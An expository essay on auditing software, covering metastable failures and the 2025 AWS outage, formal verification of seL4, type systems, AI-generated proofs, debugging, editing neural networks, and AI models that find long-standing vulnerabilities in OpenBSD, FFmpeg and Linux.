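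Resending a request is a sensible response to a lost message, and it is reasonable for the server to answer whatever arrives. Farahbakhsh and colleagues call such faults "sins of composition," because each component's attempt to recover destabilizes the other. Programmers could fix the problem in either component, by making the retrier wait longer after each attempt or by making the server answer new requests before repeated ones.

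Such failures also occur in real systems. In *Metastable Failures in the Wild*, Huang, Magnusson and colleagues (2022) searched hundreds of public incident reports and found 22 metastable failures at 11 organizations, including at least 4 of the 15 major outages at Amazon Web Services (AWS) in the previous decade. Retries kept the overload going in more than half of the cases, and the longest outage lasted over three days. Huang and colleagues relied on judgment when reports lacked detail. They acknowledge that 22 may seem few compared with other types of failure, but argue that metastable failures are important because they are severe.

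They describe the root cause as emergent behavior rather than any particular bug or hardware failure. Faulty code or settings still triggered about 45 percent of the failures, and better reviews could have prevented some of those triggers. But surges in demand were another common trigger, and code review can't prevent those. Farahbakhsh and colleagues prefer to say that there is a fault in the structure of the whole system, but under either description an auditor has no faulty line to find.

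Companies often accept the risk knowingly. Huang and colleagues give the example of a database that can handle 300 requests per second. If its operators add a cache of recent answers that handles 90 percent of requests, the system can serve 3,000 per second. The system is now much more efficient, but if the cache fails at that load, the database receives ten times as many requests as it can handle.

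### An out-of-date check at Amazon Web Services

AWS rents computing power and storage to other companies. On October 19, 2025, a race condition in its automated systems started an outage that lasted more than 14 hours. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption in the Northern Virginia (US-EAST-1) Region* (2025) explains how the outage unfolded.

DynamoDB is a database service on which many other AWS services depend. Programs find it through DNS, the internet's system for turning names into numerical addresses. AWS updates these addresses automatically. A program called the Planner regularly writes a new plan that lists which machines should receive traffic. Three copies of another program, the Enactor, work independently to put the plans into effect, so that the updates continue if one copy fails. In simplified form, each Enactor does this:

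```python
if plan.is_newer_than(current_plan):
    for address in addresses:
        apply(plan, address)
    delete_plans_much_older_than(plan)
```

All of this looks sensible. The first line prevents an Enactor from replacing a new plan with an old one, and the last clears away plans that nobody should need again. That night, the following happened:

1. One Enactor checked that its plan was newer than the current one, which was true, and started to apply it. Unusual delays then slowed it down.
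2. The Planner meanwhile produced many newer plans, and a second Enactor quickly applied one of the latest.
3. The slow Enactor reached DynamoDB's main address in the region and replaced the new plan with its own, which was by then very old. It did not repeat the check.
4. The second Enactor started its clean-up and deleted the very old plan, which was now the one in use.

The deletion removed every address for DynamoDB in the region. It also left the records in an inconsistent state that engineers had to repair because none of the Enactors could. As in the order counter, the mistake was to act on information that had changed since the program read it.

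Engineers traced the outage to DynamoDB's DNS records within 50 minutes and restored them after about two and a half hours. The trouble continued because of EC2, the AWS service that rents out virtual computers. The program that manages EC2's physical servers holds a lease on each one and has to renew it every few minutes, which requires DynamoDB. Many leases expired during the outage. When DynamoDB came back, the program tried to renew them all, but there were so many that attempts timed out and went back into the queue. AWS calls this "congestive collapse." It fits the definition of a metastable failure because the overload continued after the original cause was gone.

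AWS had no established procedure for recovering from this state. Its engineers eventually limited the incoming work and restarted some of the machines, which cleared the queues. They had probably never seen these programs fail together in this way, although AWS employees had written all of them and could read every line.

### What the text leaves out

The facts that decided what happened in these cases were mostly outside the code.

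Timing is the most obvious thing the code leaves out. The Enactor's code doesn't determine how long it will take to work through the addresses, and the three lines of the order counter don't determine when another thread will run them. Capacities and time limits are often in separate configuration files, and some may not be written down at all. Behavior also depends on the data. GE's software failed on a particular combination of alarms, and the retry model fails only when enough unanswered requests have accumulated.

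The correct behavior can depend on facts about users that no programmer could know in advance. Zave describes a case in which Alice forwards her calls to Bob, and Bob forwards his to Carol. If Alice is on vacation and Bob is her secretary, her calls should go on to Carol's phone, because that is where Bob is. But if Bob is on vacation and Alice has borrowed his office, her calls should ring in that office instead of going on to Carol, who is Bob's secretary. The settings are identical in both situations, so even a complete description of the software and its data would not show which behavior is correct.

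A system's behavior can also depend on other systems. During the AWS outage, some customers in every region of the world lost access to Redshift, a service for analyzing data, for about an hour and a half. Redshift used a login service in Northern Virginia to look up user groups, even for customers elsewhere. An auditor could find that dependency in the code, but only if she thought to check where the login service was running.

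An auditor can add some of the missing facts and then make predictions. *Analyzing Metastable Failures* (Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues, 2025) combines the mathematics of queues with simulations to predict the conditions that make a service vulnerable. *Modeling Metastability* (Haeberlen, 2025) proposes a simple model for predicting whether a system has metastable states. Brooker (2021) thought that Bronson and colleagues had overstated the novelty of their idea, because people in control engineering, health care and operations research already knew such problems well. If so, software engineers can borrow from fields with long experience of predicting them.

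Farahbakhsh and colleagues go further with a program that manages servers for a large gaming platform. The original version had caused an incident in which the number of active servers kept rising and falling. They designed a new version and proved that it would always settle after certain kinds of shock. They did not need to know where the original fault was, which is encouraging for auditors. But the proof covers only the shocks that someone has specified. Farahbakhsh and colleagues expect new kinds of shock to expose new weaknesses, as new kinds of attack do in computer security.

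### Whether modular design makes the whole predictable

The best reply to the worry about emergent behavior is that good designers prevent most interactions between parts. A large system would be impractical to build if every part could affect every other. In *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962), the social scientist Herbert Simon argued that many complex systems are nearly decomposable: the parts within each subsystem affect each other strongly, while the subsystems affect each other only weakly. His example was a building with well-insulated rooms, each divided into cubicles by thin partitions. The temperature evens out quickly within a room and slowly between rooms. Predicting the temperatures in one room over the next hour therefore requires almost no information about the other rooms, and predicting changes over several days requires only each room's average temperature.

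In *On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules* (1972), the computer scientist David Parnas recommended that each module hide a design decision from the rest of the program, a principle called information hiding. Other modules can use the module only through its interface, a short list of permitted operations. An auditor can then learn what the module is supposed to do without reading the code inside it.

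This can remove the race in the order counter completely. The programmer puts the three lines behind a lock, which admits one thread at a time:

```python
def count_order():
    with counter_lock:
        seen = shop.orders_today
        seen = seen + 1
        shop.orders_today = seen
```

If all other code accesses the counter through this function, only 2 of the 20 orders remain possible, and both give the right total. An auditor no longer has to think about how the threads interleave here and only has to check that no code bypasses the function.

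Using the same approach, with a single module controlling all access to the shared data, would probably have prevented the corruption in GE's alarm software. But a coding error let two processes write to the data at once, so a boundary that exists only in the design is not enough. Unless the programming language or the operating system enforces the boundary, the auditor has to check a million lines of code for violations.

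AWS had already divided its system into modules, separating the Planner from the Enactors and keeping the three Enactors independent so that one could fail without stopping the others. The Enactors still affected each other through the records they all changed. Each Enactor updated an address in a single, protected operation, but it checked the plan's age earlier, outside that protection. If the interface had checked the plan's age within the same operation and refused any plan older than the current one, the slow Enactor could not have done this damage. Modular design could have helped, but only if someone had designed the interface with this kind of delay in mind.

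Metastable failures are harder for defenders of modularity to explain away. In the model, the retrier and the server exchange only requests and acknowledgments, about as narrow an interface as one can imagine. Neither can see or change the other's internal data. They still interfere with each other through response time, which the interface does not specify.

Simon's idea of near decomposability helps explain why. With a short queue, a little extra demand delays some answers slightly and has no other effect, so the two components are nearly independent. Once answers take more than four steps, each component's behavior strongly affects the other's. The system is nearly decomposable in normal use but not under heavy load, although its code hasn't changed. Engineers who have watched it work well for years have mostly seen it in normal use.

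Designers can respond by limiting what a module may do, whatever the others are doing. During the AWS outage, a program that checks the health of other machines gave alternating results, so automated systems took working equipment out of service. AWS is adding a limit on how much capacity a single load balancer, which spreads traffic over many machines, can remove in this way. The limit can help even if nobody foresees why the health checks might go wrong, and an auditor can check it by reading one small part of the system.

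## What can be proved from a program's text

AWS's new limit on its load balancers lets an auditor make a claim about every possible run of that program, including runs nobody has imagined. Programmers can sometimes prove much broader such claims from a program's text, but the best-known theorems on the subject are about what no method can do.

### Why no tool can judge every program

The halting problem is to work out, from a program's text and its input, whether the program will eventually stop or run forever. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can do this correctly in every case. His argument is short. Suppose someone had written a function `halts(program, data)` that always gave the right answer. Anyone could then write this:

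```python
def contrary(program):
    if halts(program, program):
        while True:
            pass
```

Suppose a function `halts` could always determine whether a given program stops on a given input. We could then write a function `contrary` that takes a program's text and uses `halts` to check whether that program would stop if given its own text as input. `contrary` loops forever if `halts` returns yes and stops if it returns no. When `contrary` runs on its own text, `halts` has to determine whether that same run will stop. Returning yes makes the run loop forever and returning no makes it stop, so `halts` is wrong either way. Therefore no function can correctly determine, for every program and input, whether the program stops.

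Henry Gordon Rice extended the result in 1951. He proved that, for any property of behavior that some programs have and others lack, no tool can correctly decide for every program whether it has that property. Rice's theorem applies only to behavior, so it doesn't rule out checks on a program's text, such as whether it contains the word `if`, which a tool can do easily.

Suppose, for example, that a tool could always tell whether a program will ever charge a credit card. To find out whether another program stops, a programmer could disable any charges it makes and add a line at the end that charges a card. The new program charges a card exactly when the original one stops, so the tool could be used to solve the halting problem.

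Some very short programs are hard to predict in practice too:

```python
def steps_to_one(n):
    steps = 0
    while n != 1:
        if n % 2 == 0:
            n = n // 2
        else:
            n = 3 * n + 1
        steps = steps + 1
    return steps
```

This program halves an even number, triples an odd number and adds one, and repeats until it reaches 1. From 6 it goes to 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. Starting from 27 takes 111 steps, as Scientific American notes, but every number tried so far has reached 1. The Collatz conjecture is that every positive whole number does. ProofAtlas, a website for AI-assisted mathematics, still listed it as open in late October 2026. The site also lists a 2026 proof by Lech Mazur that at least a fixed share of starting numbers $n$ reach 1 within $10.46 \ln n$ steps. The number 27 is not among them, because its limit would be 34 steps.

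This function is easy to read on its own, and anyone can trace what it does with a given number, but nobody knows whether it always stops. Turing's theorem doesn't explain why, because it doesn't rule out a proof for this particular program, and someone may prove the conjecture next year.

Turing wrote in 1950 that "machines take me by surprise with great frequency," in answer to the objection that a computer can do only what people know how to order it to do. He attributed his surprise largely to his own hasty calculations, and it had little to do with his theorem. The engineers who wrote the retry loops and clean-up code behind the AWS outage were probably surprised for much the same reason.

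### Why particular programs can still be proved

The theorems rule out a single method that works for all programs, but we can still prove things about particular programs. The discount function contains no loops, so it stops. A loop that handles each item in a fixed list stops when the list runs out. The Collatz loop is difficult because its number can rise as well as fall.

Programmers can choose to write programs that are easy to reason about. For example, they might allow only loops in which some whole number gets smaller on each pass and can't fall below zero, so every loop must end. An auditor can then refuse any program that comes without a proof. She will reject some harmless programs, but she won't have to judge every program that anyone might write, which Turing and Rice showed to be impossible.

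The theorems apply to idealized computers with unlimited memory. A real computer has a finite number of possible states, so a program that receives no new input must eventually either stop or return to an earlier state and repeat forever. In principle, someone could find out whether it stops by watching for a repeat. This is impractical because even one kilobyte of memory has $2^{8192}$ possible states.

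### How a proof works

A proof about a program starts from a specification in mathematical language. For the shop's discount it could be

$$\text{discount} = 10m + 5h$$

where $m$ is 1 for members and staff and 0 for everyone else, and $h$ is 1 if the order comes to 100 dollars or more and 0 if it doesn't.

The proof also needs a formal semantics, an exact mathematical account of what each statement in the programming language does. Using it, one can calculate that the function returns $10m + 5g$, where $g$ is 1 if the order comes to more than 100 dollars. The remaining step is to show that $g = h$ for every possible order. This is false at exactly 100 dollars, so the attempt fails and exposes the fault without anyone having to think of testing that amount.

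People write proofs about long programs with a proof assistant such as Isabelle, Lean or Rocq, which accepts a proof only if each step follows by the rules of logic. A small part of the software does the final checking, so a reader has to trust that part but not whoever wrote the proof.

Much of the work in a proof is finding invariants, statements that hold before and after every operation. For the code behind the Linux memory leak that lasted 19 years, the natural invariant is that each entry's counter equals its number of current users. Anyone trying to prove that the batch code preserved this invariant would have had to consider a batch that stops where the last one stopped, and the proof would have failed for that case. A proof that depends on a missing condition can't be completed, even if reviewers overlook the omission.

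### The seL4 kernel

The best-known program with a proof of this kind is seL4, a microkernel (an operating-system kernel cut down to the functions that need full control of the hardware). Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009) proved in *seL4* that the kernel's C code does only what its specification allows. The kernel had 8,700 lines of C and 600 of assembly language, which is tiny next to Linux. Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind the project, puts the verified part at 7,500 lines of C, and the other 1,200 start the system up.

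The proof connects three descriptions of the kernel. The most abstract one specifies what each operation does but not how. For example, it allows the kernel to run any ready thread next, or none. The middle description adds that threads take turns in order of priority. The C code implements this with queues and pointers. Klein and colleagues proved that every step of the C code matches one that the middle description permits, and that every step of the middle description matches one that the abstract description permits. A large class of facts proved about the short abstract description therefore also holds for the C code.

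The proof applies whatever other programs do, so it covers malicious programs as well as faulty ones. As long as its assumptions hold, the kernel never crashes and always finishes the operations that programs request, which settles the halting problem for this one program.

Before the proof of the C code began in earnest, student projects and work on a version for other processors had revealed 16 defects in the code. The proof revealed another 144. Most were simple slips, such as typing errors or code not updated after a change, though many could have crashed the kernel or let an attacker in. An earlier stage of the proof had exposed design errors, mainly missing input checks, side effects that broke an invariant, and mistaken assumptions about what would be true at a given point. These design errors resemble the flaws that reviewers at Chromium OS tended to miss.

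All this was expensive. Writing the kernel took about 2.2 person-years, including a prototype. The proof took about 20, of which 9 went into general tools and methods and 11 into seL4 itself, and it came to 200,000 lines. At 11 person-years for 8,700 lines, a proof for all the code in Linux would take about

$$\frac{31{,}400{,}000}{8{,}700} \times 11 \approx 40{,}000 \text{ person-years}$$

Klein and colleagues expected to need only 6 person-years for another kernel of the same kind. But Linux would probably take far more work to verify than its length suggests, because proofs get harder when parts interact. One new seL4 operation, which combined a few existing ones, took a day to design and write and less than a week to verify. Another change affected less than 5 percent of the code but broke assumptions throughout the kernel, most of which a reviewer would have missed by reading only the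 changed lines. Re-verification took about a person-year.

The designers kept such interactions few. The verified kernel used a single processor core and checked for interrupts, the signals devices send when they need service, only at a few chosen points. Drivers ran outside the kernel. The programmers also avoided some features of C that make programs hard to reason about, including `goto` and calls through function pointers.

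The proofs have since grown to nearly a million lines, according to Trustworthy Systems' *The seL4 verification project*. Proofcraft (2026), a company that extends them, finished proving in August 2026 that seL4 on 64-bit Arm processors prevents applications from learning information without authorization. In June it had proved that a version for real-time uses, such as cars, is correct on a different type of processor. It is also extending the proofs to machines that run a separate copy of the kernel on each core.

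Restrictions sometimes loosen as the proofs improve. The proof about information flow used to require developers to fix in advance how much processor time each group of applications would get for as long as the system ran. Since June, it has allowed a system to switch between several fixed schedules, such as one for startup and one for normal operation. According to seL4's *Verified Configurations*, the verified versions still don't cover startup, debugging interfaces or the hardware that translates memory addresses for devices.

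### Faults outside the proof

Binary search finds a name in a sorted list by looking at the middle entry, discarding the half that can't contain the name, and repeating. In 2006 the programmer Joshua Bloch reported a fault in a published version that came with a proof. The trouble was in the line that finds the middle:

```java
int mid = (low + high) / 2;
```

The formula `(low + high) / 2` is correct in ordinary arithmetic. But Java's `int` type can't hold a whole number above 2,147,483,647, and larger sums wrap around to negative numbers. If `low` is 1.5 billion and `high` is 2 billion, the sum should be 3.5 billion, but the computer gets −794,967,296. Half of that is still negative, and no list has an entry at a negative position. Writing `low + (high - low) / 2` avoids the problem.

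The proof was valid for the whole numbers of mathematics, which have no upper limit, but it failed for programs because it wrongly assumed that `+` works the same way in them. Klein and colleagues avoided this mistake by using fixed-size numbers, such as 32-bit integers, even in their abstract specification.

Klein and colleagues assumed that the compiler, the program that translates C into machine instructions, was correct, but a compiler can also be proved correct. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) calls CompCert, a C compiler with a proof of correctness, one of the first major successes of large-scale software verification. Its proofs have eight times as many lines as the compiler itself, according to *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025), by the developers of Dafny, a programming language designed for verification. Each such proof removes one assumption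 but relies on others, and at some point somebody has to trust the hardware.

A specification can also be wrong or too weak. Klein and colleagues admit that a cynic could say their proof shows only that the code has the same bugs as the specification. They reply that the specification is about a third as long as the code when both are written in the same notation, and that it uses simpler concepts, so whole classes of bugs can't occur in it.

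An example from Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, shows how much can depend on the choice of theorem. A general-purpose AI translated the compression program zlib into Lean and proved that decompressing a compressed file always gives back the original:

$$\text{decompress}(\text{compress}(d)) = d$$

This holds at every compression level for any data $d$ smaller than $2^{30}$ bytes, about a gigabyte. But a program that left every file unchanged would satisfy the same theorem without saving any space. The theorem also does not cover what happens if an attacker sends a damaged file that the compressor never produced.

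A programmer who ran a fuzzer on a verified version of zlib found a buffer overflow, an error in which a program writes past the end of the memory set aside for it. The overflow was in Lean's runtime, which supports all Lean programs and which the proof assumed was correct. Testing is still useful for a verified program, partly because a test runs the program on a real machine, along with everything the proof left out.

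### Types as partial proofs

Many programmers get a limited form of proof from the languages they use. A type system sorts values into kinds, such as numbers and text, and restricts what a program can do with each. Before the program runs, a type checker reads the text and rejects any program that might break these rules. Some of the rejected programs would have worked. The checker avoids the limit that Rice proved because it doesn't have to be right about every program.

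With suitable types, the shop could have ruled out its repeated discount. Its programmers could define one type for list prices and another for final prices, and write a function with this first line:

```python
def apply_discount(price: ListPrice) -> FinalPrice:
```

Python doesn't enforce such declarations, but separate tools can check them. If `order.total` has the type `ListPrice`, the checker will reject a line that stores the discounted price in it, so the programmers have to keep the final price somewhere else. When a customer reloads the page, the software will start from the list price again and arrive at the same result. The types won't catch the other fault, in which an order of exactly 100 dollars gets no extra discount, because the correct and faulty conditions use the same types.

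Memory-safe languages use similar methods to prevent a program from misusing memory. In C, a program can go on using memory after releasing it, a flaw that attackers can often exploit and that reviewers at Chromium OS tended to miss. Rust's compiler keeps track of which part of the program owns each piece of data, so it rejects code like this:

```rust
finish(order);
print_receipt(&order);
```

If `finish` takes ownership of the order, it also releases the order's memory when it is done. The second line would then use memory that the program no longer holds, so the program won't compile. A human reader would have to know what happens inside `finish` to see the problem. The compiler checks every such case, and programmers have to mark any section that uses operations it can't check. An auditor worried about memory errors can start with those sections.

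The seL4 project gives a rough idea of how much a type system can guarantee. Klein and colleagues sorted their invariants into four categories. A type-safe language could have guaranteed some of the invariants in each of two categories, the rules about how objects sit in memory and the rules about what kind of object each reference points to. The hardest invariants, which took most of the effort, concerned how seL4's own algorithms work, and no general-purpose language provides those.

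### Proofs written by AI

The computer scientist Martin Kleppmann argued in *Prediction* (December 2025) that AI would make formal verification common. A language model's mistakes in writing a proof do little harm, because the checker rejects any invalid proof and the model can try again. Kleppmann would rather have an AI prove that its code is correct than have people review the code.

In a June 2026 presentation, Lean (2026) describes how Ilya Sergey, a computer scientist in Singapore, verified the checker that enforces memory rules in Move, a language for blockchain programs. Claude, Anthropic's AI model, did much of the routine work, but Sergey was still needed for new proof strategies. The result was 39,000 lines long and took 27 working days, compared with an estimated five to six months without AI.

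In October 2026, Anthropic and the verification company Theorem used Claude to prove properties of 123 open-source libraries, which are collections of code that other programs use. The proofs took a few weeks. *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) reports that they came to 180 million lines, 900 times the length of the original seL4 proof.

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how researchers turned existing fuzz tests, each aimed at one entry point of a library, into theorems. Each theorem is that the program exits normally for every input under 64 megabytes, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. There are more than $2^{500{,}000{,}000}$ such inputs, far too many for a fuzzer to try. The paper also reports that the work exposed bugs that had gone unnoticed for years.

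EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) describes proofs that 239 entry points don't crash, assuming a single thread, a fixed amount of memory and a simplified model of Linux and the processor. The proofs don't rule out other bugs. A library could return the wrong result for every input and still satisfy a theorem about not crashing. But such a weak property suits almost any program, so nobody has to write down what each library is for.

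Proving stronger properties takes more work on the specification. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, November 2026) describes how AI agents at Google DeepMind verified key parts of the code behind the messaging app Signal. The theorems include forward secrecy, which means someone who steals a user's current keys still can't read earlier messages. People guided one agent as it wrote the specifications, and other agents then searched for proofs on their own.

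The proofs are about 6.5 million lines long, but they depend on only 26,000 lines of specifications and definitions of what the machine's instructions do. An auditor who accepts Lean's checker can read those lines and skip the proofs. At ten seconds a line, that would take 72 hours, compared with nine working years for the proofs. Ten seconds is optimistic for dense mathematics, but even at ten minutes a line, the audit would take a little over two working years.

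AI has therefore greatly reduced the work of producing the proofs, but people still have to decide what to prove. They do this by reading explicit text, and although there is much less of it, they can still overlook a requirement missing from a specification, just as most reviewers of the vacation code overlooked the missing check for negative numbers.

Cryptographic code is well suited to proof because experts have often published standards that state exactly what it should do. Microsoft's *Verifying Rust cryptography in SymCrypt, from standards to code* describes a project that translates these standards into formal specifications and proves that the company's Rust code meets them. The shop's discount policy would be a worse starting point because of its gap about sales tax, and a description of everyday life would be even worse.

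### Readability and provability

A proof depends on every statement having an exact meaning from which a machine can calculate, not on whether people find the text easy to read. The proofs for Signal and for the 123 libraries are about compiled code, long sequences of machine instructions that hardly anyone would choose to read. The version of the discount function with scrambled names is just as provable as the original, as long as someone can say what `k3` and `m2` stand for in the specification.

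Proving each part correct also doesn't prove the whole system correct. In an abstract for seL4's 2026 summit, the keynote speaker Anjana Rajan points out that each component may behave exactly as proven while the system remains unpredictable. In the model of a metastable failure, someone could prove that the retrier and the server each meet their own specification, and the system could still fail indefinitely. Ruling that out requires a specification for the two components together, including the surges in demand that they should survive.

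Linux and seL4 are both kernels written mainly in C, and the source code of both is public. Linux is just as explicit as seL4, but nobody can prove that it never crashes, because it is thousands of times longer, it has no complete specification, and its developers never agreed to give up whatever would make a proof too difficult.

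## Tracing, repair and machine search in explicit code

Although nobody can prove that Linux never crashes, its developers can often find and remove the cause when it does. Qu's data alone include about 6,000 fixes a year. This record of repair is the best argument for explicit systems, and AI models have recently strengthened it by finding faults that human readers had missed for decades.

### From a wrong price to a repair

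Suppose the shop's accountant notices that a member paid $82.62 for $108 of goods, and asks an engineer to find out why.

The engineer starts by trying to reproduce the failure, which means making it happen again where she can watch. She logs in as a member, orders the same goods and sees the correct price, 91.80. But the website's log, a record of what the software did and when, shows that the customer loaded the checkout page twice. When she reloads the page too, the price drops to 82.62, so she has reproduced the failure without reading any code. Many failures are much harder to reproduce. GE's investigators, for example, had to insert delays into their alarm software before it would fail again.

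Next, she follows the execution. She adds a line that prints the order's total just before the software applies the discount:

```python
print("before discount:", order.total)
order.total = order.total * (100 - discount(customer, order)) / 100
```

When the page first loads, this prints 108. After the reload it prints 91.8, so the program is discounting a price that already includes the discount. She can make sense of these numbers only because she can read the line of code below the print statement. Researchers can record every number that a neural network computes while it answers a question, which is a more complete record than most programs keep, but they have no text that explains what the numbers stand for.

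The engineer also wants to know which change introduced the fault. A version of the software from a year ago gives the right price after a reload, and programmers have made 500 changes since then. She tests the version halfway between. If it works, the cause is among the later 250 changes; otherwise, it is among the earlier 250. Halving the range each time finds the cause in at most nine tests, because $2^9 = 512$. With 16,000 changes, it would take at most 14. Programmers call this bisection, and a script can do the whole search without analyzing the code.

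The search ends at a change described as running the checkout code again on every reload so that customers always see current prices. That was a sensible aim, so the engineer shouldn't simply undo the change.

Bisection needs a test that reliably separates good versions from faulty ones. The 19-year-old memory leak in Linux took about 20 minutes of testing to appear. Suppose that 20 minutes is the average and that the failure strikes at random. An hour of testing will then miss the fault with probability

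$$e^{-60/20} \approx 0.05$$

If the search tests seven faulty versions, it has about a 30 percent chance of passing at least one by mistake. A single mistake sends the rest of the search into the wrong half.

Some faults also have more than one origin. *Copy Fail*, a serious Linux vulnerability that came to light in 2026, grew out of three changes, according to the blogger Vivian Voss. In 2011 some encryption code began writing four bytes of temporary data into memory belonging to the program that called it, which was harmless. In 2015 the kernel gained a way to pass data straight from stored files to this code, but it kept the input separate from the output. In 2017 an optimization let input and output share memory, so the temporary data could land in the kernel's copy of a file. Voss considers each change correct in isolation. Bisection would lead to the 2017 change, but a developer would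 still have to read the other two to understand the fault.

### Changing a few lines

The engineer decides to keep the original price and store the discounted one under a new name:

```python
order.final_price = order.total * (100 - discount(customer, order)) / 100
```

Reloading the page now gives the same result every time. But other parts of the software, such as the code that prints receipts, still rely on `order.total` holding the discounted price. She can search the code for that name and check each place that uses it. The search may miss some uses, since a Python program can also assemble names while it runs, but it reduces a very large program to a short list of lines to read.

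She then has to confirm that everything else works as before. Most teams keep a set of regression tests, which are cases with known right answers, and rerun them after every change. Running these tests doesn't require reading the code, but they cover only the cases somebody thought to include.

Reading the code can also show her what a fix will leave unchanged. The other fault in the shop's software was `order.total > 100`, which should have been `order.total >= 100`. She can see from the code that correcting it changes the function's result only for orders of exactly 100 dollars, whatever the tests cover. More generally, if a run of a program never reaches the changed lines, the change can affect that run only indirectly, through things like timing and memory use. These can matter, as race conditions show, but an engineer can often rule out effects on nearly all of a program's behavior this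 way.

Repairs still go wrong, like the one that caused the Linux memory leak. Comparing the old and new text would have shown the developer which lines had changed, but he also needed to know why the line he removed was there.

Only some of this work depends on readable code. The engineer could have reproduced the failure, bisected the history and run the regression tests on a program in a language she had never seen. She needed to read the code to interpret the printout, understand the change that caused the failure, and write a repair whose effects she could limit.

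### Correcting a neural network

Suppose instead that a language model names the wrong person as head of a company. Its developers can easily reproduce the failure by asking again. They can also keep regression tests, which are questions the model should answer as it did before. Finding the cause and limiting the effects of a repair are much harder.

Developers usually correct a model by training it further, which adjusts a great many of its numbers at once. Researchers have also devised methods for editing a single fact. A common approach treats one layer of the network as a table of numbers $W$ that turns each input, a list of numbers $k$, into an output $Wk$. If $k_*$ is the input that represents the company and $v_*$ is the output that would lead to the right name, the simplest edit is

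$$W' = W + \frac{(v_* - Wk_*)\,k_*^{T}}{k_*^{T}k_*}$$

This gives $W'k_* = v_*$, as intended. For any other input $k$, it gives

$$W'k = Wk + \frac{k_*^{T}k}{k_*^{T}k_*}\,(v_* - Wk_*)$$

The fraction measures how much the two inputs overlap. If it is 0, the edit does not affect the other input. If it is 0.6, the other input receives 60 percent of a correction meant only for the first. The inputs for related companies may well overlap, and so may the inputs for things no person would consider related.

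Practical methods try to choose a correction that disturbs typical inputs as little as possible. But if the inputs whose outputs should stay the same already span every direction the layer can distinguish, any edit to the layer will change at least one of those outputs. The model's answers may still stay the same, because a small disturbance may have no effect on the later layers. Engineers can find out only by testing the edited model on other questions, and they can't test them all.

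An edit can also change too little. A model that now names the right person as head of a company may still give the wrong answer when asked which company that person runs, because it may compute the two answers from different numbers.

Explicit repairs aren't always local either. A change to the rule that defines "staff" would affect discounts, door passes and anything else that uses the word. But in the explicit system an engineer can look up which rules use the word before she makes the change, whereas with the neural network she has to make the change and see what happens.

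### Faults that machines found by reading

In fault search there is no failure to trace. AI models have become much better at it since 2025.

In an early example, security researcher Sean Heelan was auditing ksmbd, the part of Linux that shares files over a network. *How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899* describes how he gave the code to OpenAI's o3 model, which found a previously unknown vulnerability. The model had no tools and couldn't run the program, so it worked only from the text of the code.

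Later models combine reading with experiment. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng et al., 2026) describes how Anthropic tested a new model on widely used open-source programs. The researchers put a program and its source code on an isolated machine and asked the model to find a vulnerability. The model typically read the code to identify possible vulnerabilities, then ran the program to check whether they were real. Many copies worked at once, each starting from a different file, beginning with those the model had rated most likely to contain serious faults. Another copy then judged whether each reported bug was real and important.

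One of the faults was a 27-year-old bug in OpenBSD, an operating system with a strong reputation for security. It was in code that tracks which parts of a transmission have arrived. When the receiving computer reports that it has a range of data, OpenBSD updates a list of the gaps that remain. The code checked that the end of the reported range was plausible but didn't check the start. That omission was harmless by itself. Elsewhere, the code could delete the last gap in the list and then try to attach a new gap to it, which would crash the machine. That sequence seemed impossible, because it required a number to be both lower than one value and higher than a larger one.

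The comparisons, however, subtracted fixed-size integers, which gives wrong answers if the numbers are too far apart. The published version of binary search failed for a similar reason. Because nothing checked the start of the range, numbers that far apart could reach the comparisons, and the seemingly impossible condition could hold. Each piece looked harmless alone, so a reader had to put them all together to see the fault.

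Carlini and colleagues ran the search on OpenBSD about a thousand times, for a total of less than 20,000 dollars. One run, which cost under 50 dollars, found the 27-year-old fault, and the search also produced several dozen other findings. The total is the fairer figure for the cost of finding the fault because, as they point out, nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed.

A second fault had existed for 16 years in FFmpeg, which many programs use to play and convert video. Each video frame consists of one or more slices, and FFmpeg keeps a table of which slice each small block of the picture belongs to. In this table, 65,535 means that the block belongs to no slice. But the code that numbers the slices has no upper limit, so a slice could in principle also be numbered 65,535. The program would then mistake a block that doesn't exist for part of that slice, and write outside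 the memory it had set aside. Ordinary videos have only a handful of slices per frame, so they never triggered the fault.

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that automated testing tools had run the faulty line five million times without exposing the problem. Running a line many times doesn't reveal a fault if the line never receives the value it mishandles. A reader of the code can notice that two things share a number without needing a run in which they collide. The search of FFmpeg cost about 10,000 dollars over several hundred runs and also found other vulnerabilities.

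FFmpeg's version history also shows why a fault's age can be hard to state. The confusion over 65,535 goes back to 2003, when developers added the code for this video format, but it became a vulnerability only in 2010, when someone reorganized the code.

Language models can also find faults that result from a combination of changes. A team found the Linux kernel bug Copy Fail after pointing a language model at the kernel for "about an hour," according to The Stack's *Linux bug "Copy Fail"*. By then, the last of the three changes Voss identified was about nine years old.

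### Why the models could check their own work

Nearly all the examples that Carlini and colleagues describe are memory errors, which they chose partly because such errors are easy to confirm. A standard tool monitors the program as it runs and reports a memory error when it occurs, so a fault that a model has only imagined will not trigger a report. They had found no false alarms in FFmpeg, and all 112 bugs that an earlier Anthropic model reported in the Firefox web browser turned out to be real.

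A memory error is a fault in any program, but the shop's overcharge on orders of exactly 100 dollars is a fault only because of the shop's policy, so no general-purpose tool can detect it. The results on memory errors may therefore be a poor guide to how well a model would find faults in code whose specification is vague or missing.

Rating the severity of a fault also takes some judgment. Professional reviewers examined 198 of the model's reports and agreed exactly with its severity rating in 89 percent of cases, and to within one level in 98 percent. The researchers had already filtered the reports, so these figures don't measure how often the model's first suspicions were wrong.

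Carlini and colleagues also found a vulnerability in a program that isolates virtual machines running on the same hardware. The program was written in a memory-safe language, but the fault was in an operation that the language lets programmers exempt from its checks. Such programs can't avoid these operations because they have to control hardware directly. This supports the advice to start an audit with the exempt sections, and it shows why auditors can't assume a program is safe just because it is written in a memory-safe language.

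### Nearly a thousand flaws in one scan

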